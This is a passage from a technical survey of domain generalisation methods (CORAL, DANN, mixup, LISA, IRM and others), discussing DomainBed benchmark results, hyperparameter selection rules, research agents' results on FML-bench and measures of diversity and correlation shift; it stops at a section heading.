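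DANN also has more settings to tune than CORAL. In the search of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, DANN had eight settings of its own, including $\lambda$, the width and depth of the domain classifier, and the number of steps it takes for each step of the featuriser. It also had separate learning rates for the two sides. CORAL adds one setting, the weight on its penalty. Each algorithm got 20 random trials per test domain, which covers one extra setting much better than eight or more. This may partly explain why CORAL had the highest average score in that benchmark and DANN scored slightly below ERM.

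DANN needs extra computation to train a second network, though that network is usually much smaller than the featuriser. CORAL adds no weights, but its covariance matrices grow with the square of the number of features. Sun and Saenko applied it to 31 outputs in batches of 128, which is enough data for a reasonable estimate. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its last layer, so each covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries. An estimate from 32 images has zero variance in most directions of feature space, and even two batches from the same domain would give a positive penalty.

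## What does mixup do, and why might blending examples help on new domains?

Mixup trains a network on blends of pairs of examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined the blend of two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ as

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

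Mixup applies the same weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to the inputs and the labels. The Beta distribution is symmetric around one half, and $\alpha$ controls its shape. With $\alpha = 1$, all weights are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ puts most weights close to 0 or 1, so most blends nearly match one of the originals. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup approaches ERM. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on ERM and that large values led to underfitting.

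Suppose a medical scan has only two pixels. Scan A has brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8 and shows a disease (label 1), while scan B has values of 0.6 and 0.4 and is healthy (label 0). With $\lambda = 0.7$, the first pixel of the blend is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, the second is 0.68, and the label is 0.7. The cross-entropy on the blend is 0.61 if the model's predicted probability of disease is 70%, and 0.76 if the probability is 90%. On scan A alone, 90% would have the lower loss. Mixup therefore discourages confident predictions on inputs that lie between examples of different classes.

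The method takes a few lines of code and adds very little computation. The original version doesn't need domain labels.

### Blending across domains and inside the network

Ordinary mixup draws both examples at random from the pooled data. Inter-domain mixup, the version in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, pairs a batch from one training domain with a batch from another, regardless of their labels. It might blend a photograph of a dog with a cartoon of a guitar, giving a label that is part dog and part guitar.

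Averaging two images is easy because they have the same grid of pixels. Two sentences have no such grid, and neither do two molecules with different numbers of atoms. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) blends hidden features instead:

1. Pick a layer at random from a chosen set.
2. Run two batches through the network up to that layer.
3. Blend their features and their labels with the same $\lambda$.
4. Run the blended features through the remaining layers.
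5. Compute the loss and update the whole network, including the layers before the blend.

For text, mixup can blend the outputs of a language model such as BERT. For graphs, it can blend the fixed-length lists of numbers that the network produces to summarise each graph.

The benefit of mixup depends on where in the network the examples are blended. Zhang and colleagues compared several positions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with two strengths of weight penalty. Taking the better result for each, the test error was 5.18% for ERM, 4.24% for blended inputs, 4.44% for features blended before the first block of layers and 5.15% for features blended just before the final pooling and classification. The late blend had almost no benefit, perhaps because everything after it is linear up to the final probabilities, so the raw outputs already change in a straight line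 between two sets of features. This is a concern for text and graphs, where a late blend is often the easiest to implement.

### Smoother predictions and the space between domains

Zhang and colleagues argue that mixup makes a network behave more linearly between training examples, which reduces erratic changes in its predictions. On CIFAR-10, they tested networks at points between pairs of images. The network trained with mixup predicted a class belonging to neither image less often, and its predictions were less sensitive to small changes in the input.

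Mixup also makes memorisation harder. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, test error at the end of training was 44.6% with ERM and 12.7% with mixup ($\alpha = 32$). This could matter in domain generalisation, since memorisation makes the IRM and V-REx penalties ineffective. With the normal labels, mixup reduced one network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%. But all these test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

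A second argument for why mixup might help on new domains is that blends fill the space between the training domains. If scans from one hospital have an average brightness of 0.3 and those from another 0.5, blends of the two cover the values in between, so scans from a third hospital at 0.4 would be closer to the training data. However, the blends are not realistic scans, because each one superimposes scans of two patients.

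A hospital at 0.8 would still be outside the range. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes the blends as lying on the line segments that connect pairs of training examples. Blending more examples at once would not extend the range either, and Zhang and colleagues found no further gain from combining three or more. They left open whether mixup could extrapolate beyond the data. V-REx can extrapolate because it allows negative weights, which mixup never uses.

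One way around this is to shift features towards the expected target domain and then blend them with the original ones, as *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) does, so that predictions change smoothly between the two. This requires some knowledge of the target, which is usually unavailable in domain generalisation.

### Why ordinary mixup keeps the colour rule

On Coloured MNIST, ordinary mixup leaves the link between colour and label as strong as before. To see this, code the label, colour and shape of each image as +1 or −1. In the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.70, and shape matches it 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.50. For a given $\lambda$, blending random pairs multiplies the covariance of colour and label by

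$$\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$$

Mixup multiplies the variances of colour and the label, and their covariance, by the same factor, so their correlation is still 0.70. The correlations of shape with the label and with colour don't change either.

The best linear predictor under squared error is therefore the same one that Kamath and colleagues calculated for ERM, and it is wrong on 90% of the examples in the test domain.

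Pairing images across the two training domains makes no difference. The correlation between colour and label is 0.6 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, and it averages 0.70 in blends of the two. In the test domain it is −0.8, far outside the range these blends can produce.

Mixup can change the best fit for models that are not linear. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves this with a logistic model and two possible inputs, for which the label is positive 25% and 75% of the time. Unlike ERM, mixup does not reproduce these frequencies exactly. If the two inputs are equally common, solving the example gives mixup predictions of 25.2% and 74.8%. This tiny change only makes the model less confident, which would not stop it from relying on colour.

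### Selective mixing

Mixup can weaken a spurious link if the pairs are chosen carefully. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced LISA, which has two pairing rules. The first blends examples with the same label from different domains, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land, so that the background varies but the label doesn't. The second blends examples with different labels from the same domain, such as a waterbird and a landbird that are both on land, so that only the label varies.

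In these examples, the domain is the background, and in Yao and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST it is the colour. The choice matters a great deal. The table shows how strongly colour and shape correlate with the label in the running example under each kind of pairing, with $\lambda$ drawn from Beta(2, 2), as in their experiments:

| Pairing | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| No blending, or ordinary mixup | 0.70 | 0.50 |
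| Same label, different colour | 0 | 0.60 |
| Same colour, different label | 0 | 0.32 |
| Same label, different training domain | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Same training domain, different label | 0.49 | 0.32 |

If the rules use colour as the domain, colour no longer predicts the label, but shape still does. If they use the two training domains, colour still predicts the label better than shape does, because each colour is associated with the same label in both domains. On this task, LISA therefore needs colour labels for the training images, as GroupDRO does.

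For each batch, LISA selects the first rule with probability $p_{\text{sel}}$ and the second otherwise, then pairs every example with a partner that fits the rule. Yao and colleagues set $p_{\text{sel}}$ to 0.5 on three datasets with strong spurious links and used only the first rule on the other six. They blended hidden features for text, and for some image datasets they used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another.

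The table gives accuracy on the worst group for the four datasets with known misleading attributes. "Upweighting" gives small groups more influence in training.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary mixup with upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
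| GroupDRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA had the highest score on every dataset but Waterbirds. Ordinary mixup barely helped on Coloured MNIST, as expected from the calculation. When Yao and colleagues tried to predict an image's colour from the network's outputs, they succeeded 83% of the time for ERM, 92% for ordinary mixup and 58% for LISA.

The other five datasets tested new domains, such as tissue scans from a new hospital or product reviews by new customers. LISA beat ERM on all five, by 0.9 to 6.8 percentage points, while ordinary mixup beat it on only two. The largest gain was on the tissue scans, where LISA scored 77.1% and ERM 70.3%, but repeated runs of each method varied by more than six points. On three of the five, including the tissue scans, LISA worked best when it ignored the domains and blended any two examples with the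 same label, so its success there is not evidence for blending across domains.

On photographs of cats and dogs, LISA's advantage over ERM grew as the training backgrounds became less like the test backgrounds, from 1.2 points for the most similar to 4.3 points for the least similar.

Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and ordinary mixup in a simplified setting. The proof assumes two labels, two domains, linear classifiers, normally distributed features and a strong enough link between domain and label. When they removed this link by balancing the groups, LISA lost its advantage. On balanced Coloured MNIST it scored 73.2%, compared with 73.7% for ERM and 74.3% for ordinary mixup.

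### Is it the mixing or the sampling?

The zeros in the correlation table would appear even without blending. Either colour-based rule selects images in which both colours appear equally often for each label, so training on those images unblended would also make colour useless for predicting the label. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) raise this as a general objection to selective mixing in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*.

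The Waterbirds dataset shows how large the effect can be. Waterbirds on land make up 1% of the training images, and landbirds on land make up 73%. If every image is paired with one that has the same background and the other label, waterbirds on land are always paired with landbirds on land, so each group makes up about 37% of the images used. The two groups on water, originally 22% and 4%, each make up 13%. Selecting the pairs therefore does much of the balancing before any images are blended.

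To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues trained on the selected pairs without blending them. They dropped half of the images at random to keep the batch size the same, and ran each method nine times on five datasets:

- **Waterbirds:** The best form of selective mixing did no better than sampling all groups equally, and ordinary mixup did worse than ERM.
- **CivilComments:** The best pairing rule worked better without blending, and no variant beat equal sampling of the groups.
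- **Hospital readmissions:** Blending and resampling each helped a little, and their effects added up.
- **Titles of research papers:** The effects again added up, and ordinary mixup clearly beat ERM.
- **Yearbook portraits from different decades:** Blending portraits with the same label helped, although this rule does not change the balance of the labels. Combining it with equal sampling of the labels gave the best result.

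Resampling therefore explains all of the gain on some datasets and part of it on others. Teney and colleagues attributed "much" of the improvement to resampling in a 2023 version of their paper, and "some" of it in the abstract of the 2024 version. Their main experiments on Waterbirds and CivilComments trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, but fine-tuning the whole network gave similar results.

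The benefit from resampling also depends on the test data being more balanced than the training data. All five datasets met this condition, two of them because worst-group accuracy gives every group equal importance. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, so that the imbalance grew from training to test, the methods that had helped now hurt performance.

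Yao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On Coloured MNIST, upweighting alone accounts for 66 of the 73 points LISA gains over ERM, and adding ordinary mixup brings this to 72. Their training procedure for these four datasets also drew a batch from each group, which would itself balance the data. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) trained on images of which 95% contained a misleading cue, and found that blending images that had the cue with images that didn't worked better than ordinary mixup, where about 90% of pairs would be two images with the cue. But this pairing also raises the share of images without the cue from 5% to 50%, so resampling could explain some of this gain too.

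*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, indirectly supports the objection. Tan and colleagues tested text classifiers on clinical notes and online comments from two sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and at test time they reversed this. Average worst-group accuracy over three datasets was 57% for ERM, 58% for ordinary mixup and 62% for LISA. Repeating examples from the rare groups gave 64%, and discarding examples from the common ones gave 65%. LISA beat all the other specialised algorithms, including IRM, GroupDRO, DANN and CORAL, but not these two simple ways of balancing the data. Tan and colleagues did not train on LISA's pairs without blending, so their results cannot show how much of its four-point gain over mixup came from the choice of pairs.

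## Does any of the six beat plain training when all are tuned alike?

Only CORAL beats plain training (ERM) with any consistency, and its average lead on images is about one point. The main evidence comes from DomainBed, a software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built because published comparisons were hard to trust. Researchers had tested each new algorithm on their own choice of datasets and networks, and some never explained how they chose the hyperparameters. A gap between two algorithms could therefore come from how carefully each was tuned, as with ERM's widely differing scores on Waterbirds.

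### Three ways to choose hyperparameters

In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose hyperparameters using a validation set from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such set, because they have no data from the test domain. Choosing $\lambda$ for IRM therefore requires an assumption about how the new domain will differ from the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete.

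They compare three rules. Suppose hospitals A, B and C supply the training data and hospital D is the test domain:

- **Training-domain validation:** Train on 80% of the data from A, B and C, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the other 20%. This makes sense if D resembles the other hospitals.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** For each combination of settings, train one network on A and B, one on A and C, and one on B and C. Test each network on the hospital missing from its training data, choose the settings with the best average, and retrain on all three hospitals. This makes sense if all four hospitals are random draws from one population of hospitals.
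- **Test-domain validation (the oracle):** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on a labelled sample from D. This is not a valid way to compare algorithms, since it uses data that should be unavailable, but it gives an idea of what better tuning could achieve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one look per combination of settings, at the end of training, which rules out early stopping.

The choice of rule can decide the result. The table shows the validation accuracy of the colour and shape rules on Coloured MNIST when the domain with reversed colours is the test domain:

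| Selection rule | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 85% | 75% |
| Oracle | 10% | 75% |

If IRM learned shape in one trial and colour in another, only the oracle would keep the network that works in the test domain.

### The testbed

DomainBed's first full release had fourteen algorithms, including ERM and the six, and seven image datasets:

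| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
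| Terra Incognita | Camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each domain took a turn as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of all the hyperparameters, including shared ones such as the learning rate. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their standard errors include the variation from these choices. In total, they trained 58,000 networks. The two MNIST datasets used a small convolutional network, and the others used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with the same random crops, flips and colour changes for every algorithm.

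Testing algorithms under common conditions changes how they compare with ERM. ERM averaged 81.9% across four of the datasets, while the best competing published results on each averaged 81.6%, partly because some earlier work used a smaller network. Only on PACS was a published result better than ERM's, with representation self-challenging reaching 87.8% against 85.5%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran that algorithm in DomainBed, it scored 85.2%.

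### Scores with training-domain validation

The table gives accuracy in the test domain, averaged over each dataset's domains and the three repetitions:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | DANN | CORAL | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
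| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| **Average** | **66.6** | **65.4** | **65.6** | **64.8** | **66.1** | **67.5** | **66.7** |

The average obscures large differences between datasets and between test domains. Rotated MNIST barely separates the algorithms, because they all score about 98%. On Coloured MNIST, the averages are near 52%, but scores depend heavily on the test domain. When the test domain is one of the two ordinary ones, the training data includes the reversed domain, which makes colour unreliable, so ERM scores 71.7% and 72.9%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. When the reversed domain is the test domain, ERM and all six algorithms score about 10%.

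DomainNet has the opposite effect, making some algorithms look worse than they do on the other datasets. V-REx falls behind ERM overall only because of DomainNet, where it trails by 7.3 points. Across the other six datasets, it leads by 0.1. Leaving out DomainNet also reduces IRM's deficit from 1.2 points to about a quarter of a point, and GroupDRO's from 1.8 to 0.8.

The low DomainNet scores may have different causes. The standard errors for IRM and V-REx are almost 3 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, which suggests that some of their searches found no good settings. GroupDRO's standard error is only 0.2, so its problem is more systematic. It may have put too much weight on a domain that stays difficult however long the network trains, possibly infographics. When infographics was the test domain, and therefore absent from training, GroupDRO's accuracy was 7% lower than ERM's in relative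 terms, compared with 13% to 28% lower for the other test domains.

CORAL is never behind ERM in the table, and its largest lead is 2.2 points on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, apparently referring to the averages. The Office-Home gap is about five times its standard error, but there were only three repetitions, and the table contains 42 comparisons with ERM, so one or two large gaps could arise by chance. Mixup makes similar gains to CORAL's on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, but loses about as much on PACS and DomainNet.

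### Scores with the other two rules

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |

CORAL comes first under every rule. Under the leave-one-domain-out rule, it leads ERM by 1.8 points, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule. Much of this lead comes from Terra Incognita, where CORAL is 4.9 points ahead but both standard errors are large, and from Coloured MNIST, where it is 3.0 points ahead. Without these two datasets, the lead is 0.9 points.

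The Coloured MNIST scores show how choosing settings by leaving out a domain can go wrong. When the test domain is the one where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, the two training domains are those where it does so 90% and 10% of the time. A network trained on only one of them learns to predict from colour, or its reverse, and is wrong about 90% of the time in the other. A network that gives every digit the same label is wrong only half the time, so the rule selects settings under which the network learns almost nothing. As a result, ERM's accuracy in the two ordinary domains falls from about 72% to 50%. One of CORAL's searches seems to have avoided this problem, which would explain CORAL's lead here. The same problem accounts for about 60% of the drop in ERM's overall average, from 66.6% to 63.2%.

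V-REx has the lowest average under this rule, partly because of a single result. On Rotated MNIST with digits turned by 60 degrees, it scored 74.0% with a standard error of 20.1, while ERM and the other five all scored above 96%. Apparently one of its three repetitions failed badly.

With the oracle, IRM and V-REx do beat ERM on Coloured MNIST, averaging 67.7% and 67.0% over its three domains compared with 57.8% for ERM. The whole advantage comes from the reversed domain. GroupDRO reaches 61.1%, while DANN, CORAL and mixup stay within a point of ERM. The advantage of IRM and V-REx doesn't extend to the other datasets. Without Coloured MNIST and DomainNet, V-REx is about 0.2 points behind ERM and IRM is 1.8 points behind.

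Oracle selection can also lower a score. IRM's accuracy on DomainNet falls from 33.9% with training-domain validation to 28.0% with the oracle, probably because oracle selection always uses the last checkpoint, even if an earlier one was better.

ERM gains 2.1 points from oracle selection, more than any of the six algorithms gains over ERM under training-domain validation. Most of this gain comes from Coloured MNIST and Terra Incognita, where validation accuracy on the training domains is a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones. On those two datasets, a better way of choosing hyperparameters could help more than a better algorithm.

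### Was the search fair?

A common objection is that tuning can switch the algorithms off. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain most of the ties this way, since many of the algorithms behave like ERM when their penalty weight is small. They drew IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$ from between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about one trial in six had a value below 1. Training-domain validation favours small weights whenever the penalty lowers accuracy on the training domains. A tie with ERM is therefore weak evidence about how an algorithm performs with a large penalty weight.

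The comparison is still fair for someone choosing an algorithm, because that person faces the same difficulty. If only test data can identify the useful value of $\lambda$, IRM is of little practical help. The search range was also adequate on Coloured MNIST. When we scored the two fixed rules, the shape rule scored better under IRM once $\lambda$ exceeded about 19, and more than half of the trials used values above that. The oracle's results confirm that some trials worked, so training-domain validation must have discarded them.

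The published range for mixup's $\alpha$, 1 to 10,000, is harder to defend because it excludes both DomainBed's default of 0.2 and the small values that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. At the upper end, nearly every blend is half one image and half another. If the experiments used this range, mixup's score probably understates how well it can perform.

Twenty trials may also be too few. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked this by running 100 trials on PACS. Going from 20 trials to 100 changed accuracy from 85.5% to 85.2% with training-domain validation, and from 86.7% to 88.0% with the oracle. However, they did this only for ERM, which has four settings to tune (learning rate, batch size, weight penalty and dropout). DANN has about three times as many, so a longer search could help it more.

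In an earlier version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, it probably changes only the images. An algorithm designed for unstable links between features and labels can therefore show its advantage on only one dataset, where the usual selection rule hides its success.

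Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that their negative result holds only for the conditions they tested. They also question the datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. It is unclear how much any algorithm could outperform ERM on these datasets. For example, a network trained without cartoons may be unable to learn some of what it needs to recognise them.

### Later results in the same testbed

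ERM can score higher than it did in DomainBed. In *ERM++*, Teterwak and colleagues (2023) tuned parts of plain training that earlier comparisons had largely neglected, including its length, starting weights and additional regularisation. They report an improvement of over 5% on five of the datasets with a ResNet-50, enough to overtake the specialised algorithms of the time. A new algorithm can therefore beat DomainBed's original ERM scores without beating well-tuned plain training.

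The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) designed one that prevents a small share of the weights from dominating training. They report that it beat established optimisers on five of the datasets and improved existing domain generalisation algorithms. If so, switching optimiser could help both ERM and the six algorithms without showing which is best.

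Some newer algorithms do much better than the six on Coloured MNIST. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) first train a network with ERM, then retrain its last layer against an adversary that searches for the worst test domain consistent with their causal assumptions. With training-domain validation, this method scored 76.0% in the reversed domain, about as high as digit shape alone allows, while the six scored about 10%. To do well under this selection rule, an algorithm has to avoid colour in nearly all its trials, because any trial that uses colour will score higher in validation.

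The method did not repeat this success on PACS, where it scored 84.6% and ERM scored 85.5%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim took the scores for ERM and the other algorithms from DomainBed's published tables and started their own image networks from differently pretrained weights, so the conditions were not identical.

Another approach is to use the data to choose which kind of invariance to enforce. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three conditions: the one IRM uses, the one DANN and CORAL use, and the class-by-class version of the latter that C-DANN uses. Their method measures how badly the features violate each condition and shifts weight towards the condition the features can satisfy while still predicting the label. They report the best accuracy to date on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, and better results on Coloured MNIST than methods that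 enforce one fixed condition. These results fit the DomainBed evidence that none of the conditions suits every dataset.

Comparisons from 2026 outside DomainBed found similar results. Grunenwald and colleagues report wins for IRM over ERM on fixed text features, but they chose $\lambda$ on the test domain, so these wins count as oracle scores. In Napoli and Borin's much larger study of motion sensor data, other objectives also rarely had a consistent lead over ERM.

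### What AI research agents achieved

DomainBed is also used to test whether AI systems can invent better algorithms. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the code for ERM and asked them to improve its accuracy in new domains. Each agent repeatedly proposes a change, edits the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next change. Each had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. The agents saw only validation scores, and Zou and colleagues measured the best version on separate test data at the end. The table shows the average gain over ERM in percentage points, counting any loss as zero. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

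| Agent | How it searches | Coloured MNIST | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Expands the best version so far in a tree of experiments | 24.5 ± 18.2 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 24.2 ± 20.0 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| AIDE | Improves the best version in a tree and repairs failed ones | 23.1 ± 19.8 | 1.1 ± 0.5 |
| AIRA | Balances promising and little-explored branches of a tree | 16.5 ± 21.1 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |
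| The AI Scientist v1 | Tests a list of separate ideas | 7.1 ± 4.1 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score rises | 6.7 ± 5.3 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |

ERM started at 28.7% on Coloured MNIST, the same as its oracle score in DomainBed's reversed domain. The best average gain raises this to about 53%, only slightly above chance for two classes and below the 58.5% that IRM reached with the oracle. The spread is so wide that some runs must have done much better than others.

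On Office-Home, the gains were small for every agent. ERM's starting score was 86.3%, about 20 points above its score in DomainBed, so the two setups must differ substantially, and the gains are not comparable with CORAL's 2.2 points.

Zou and colleagues class both tasks among those where few code changes help. This may explain why Autoresearch came last on both, though it did nearly as well as the best agent across all 18 tasks. It discards any change that does not bring an immediate improvement, so it cannot develop an idea that only helps after several steps. All six agents ran on GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so newer agents may do better.

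Results from an earlier version of the benchmark are a reason for some caution about gains that end near 50%. In that version, Zou and colleagues tested older models and reported the best of three runs by test score. ERM started at 22.5% on Coloured MNIST, and The AI Scientist with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.1 both raised it to exactly 50.36%. Two different agents are unlikely to reach the same figure by learning to recognise shapes. More likely, both produced networks that give every digit the same label, which requires no knowledge of digits but scores far better than relying on colour in the reversed domain.

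## For which kinds of shift and data have the algorithms helped?

The algorithms have helped most clearly when a known group is rare in the training data, or when the correlation between a misleading feature and the label changes as sharply as it does for colour in Coloured MNIST. For new hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, the gains are usually small or absent. DomainBed's averages mix these cases, so several researchers have sorted the results by kind of shift.

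### Two measures of shift

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of shift in features that do not determine the label, such as drawing style or the colour of a digit. Under diversity shift, some of these features, such as the pencil lines of a sketch, occur only in training or only at test time. Under correlation shift, the same features occur in both, but their correlation with the label differs.

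Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of such a feature $z$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both run from 0 to 1. If all training images are photographs and all test images are sketches, the diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If half of the test images are sketches and the rest are photographs, it is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

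On Coloured MNIST, red and green occur in every domain, so the diversity shift is zero. Each colour makes up half of the images, so the square-root term is 0.5 for each. A red digit has an 85% chance of having label 1 in the pooled training data and a 10% chance in the test domain. The probability of each label therefore differs by 0.75 between training and test, and the correlation shift is ½ × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

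The relevant features of real images aren't known, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, given the image and its label, and apply the formulas to the features it learns. They checked the method on a version of Coloured MNIST in which the link between colour and label differed by 80 percentage points between training and test. The formula gives 0.80, and their estimate was 0.67. The estimate fell to zero as they reduced the difference to zero.

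| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue scans from five hospitals) | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in various settings) | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Most datasets in the table have almost entirely one kind of shift. The estimate for Camelyon17 is very rough, with an error of ±0.80 and a value above the theoretical maximum. ImageNet-V2 is a later test set for ImageNet whose pictures look almost the same as the originals, yet its estimated correlation shift is surprisingly close to that of Coloured MNIST.

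*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, describing diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. However, the measures are hard to use for choosing an algorithm, because estimating them takes labelled examples from the test domain. Someone preparing a model for an unknown hospital could only measure the shifts among the hospitals already in the training data.

### Results on each side

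Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 other algorithms on seven of these datasets. They followed DomainBed's search procedure, but on every dataset except Coloured MNIST they used ResNet-18, a smaller network than DomainBed's ResNet-50. For Coloured MNIST and CelebA, they chose hyperparameters on the test domain.

In the table's ranking score, an algorithm gains a point for each dataset on which it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and loses a point for each on which it trails ERM by more than that.

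| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | DANN | CORAL | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Office-Home | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| **Score, diversity shift** | **0** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−2** | **0** | **−2** |
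| Coloured MNIST | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 27.6 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| **Score, correlation shift** | **0** | **0** | **+1** | **+1** | **−3** | **−1** | **−1** |

None of the six algorithms has a positive score under diversity shift, and ERM's average over the four datasets with that shift, 70.5%, is higher than any of theirs. The score is crude, because ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero and CORAL therefore gets a full point there for a lead of 0.1.

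Under correlation shift, V-REx and GroupDRO come out ahead, but only because of Coloured MNIST, where V-REx beats ERM by 26 points and GroupDRO beats it by less than 3. On the real photographs of CelebA and NICO, none of the six algorithms beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error. GroupDRO gained almost nothing on CelebA when its groups were the training domains, as in DomainBed, whereas groups that combined hair colour and gender had brought large gains in earlier experiments.

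### Shifts made to order

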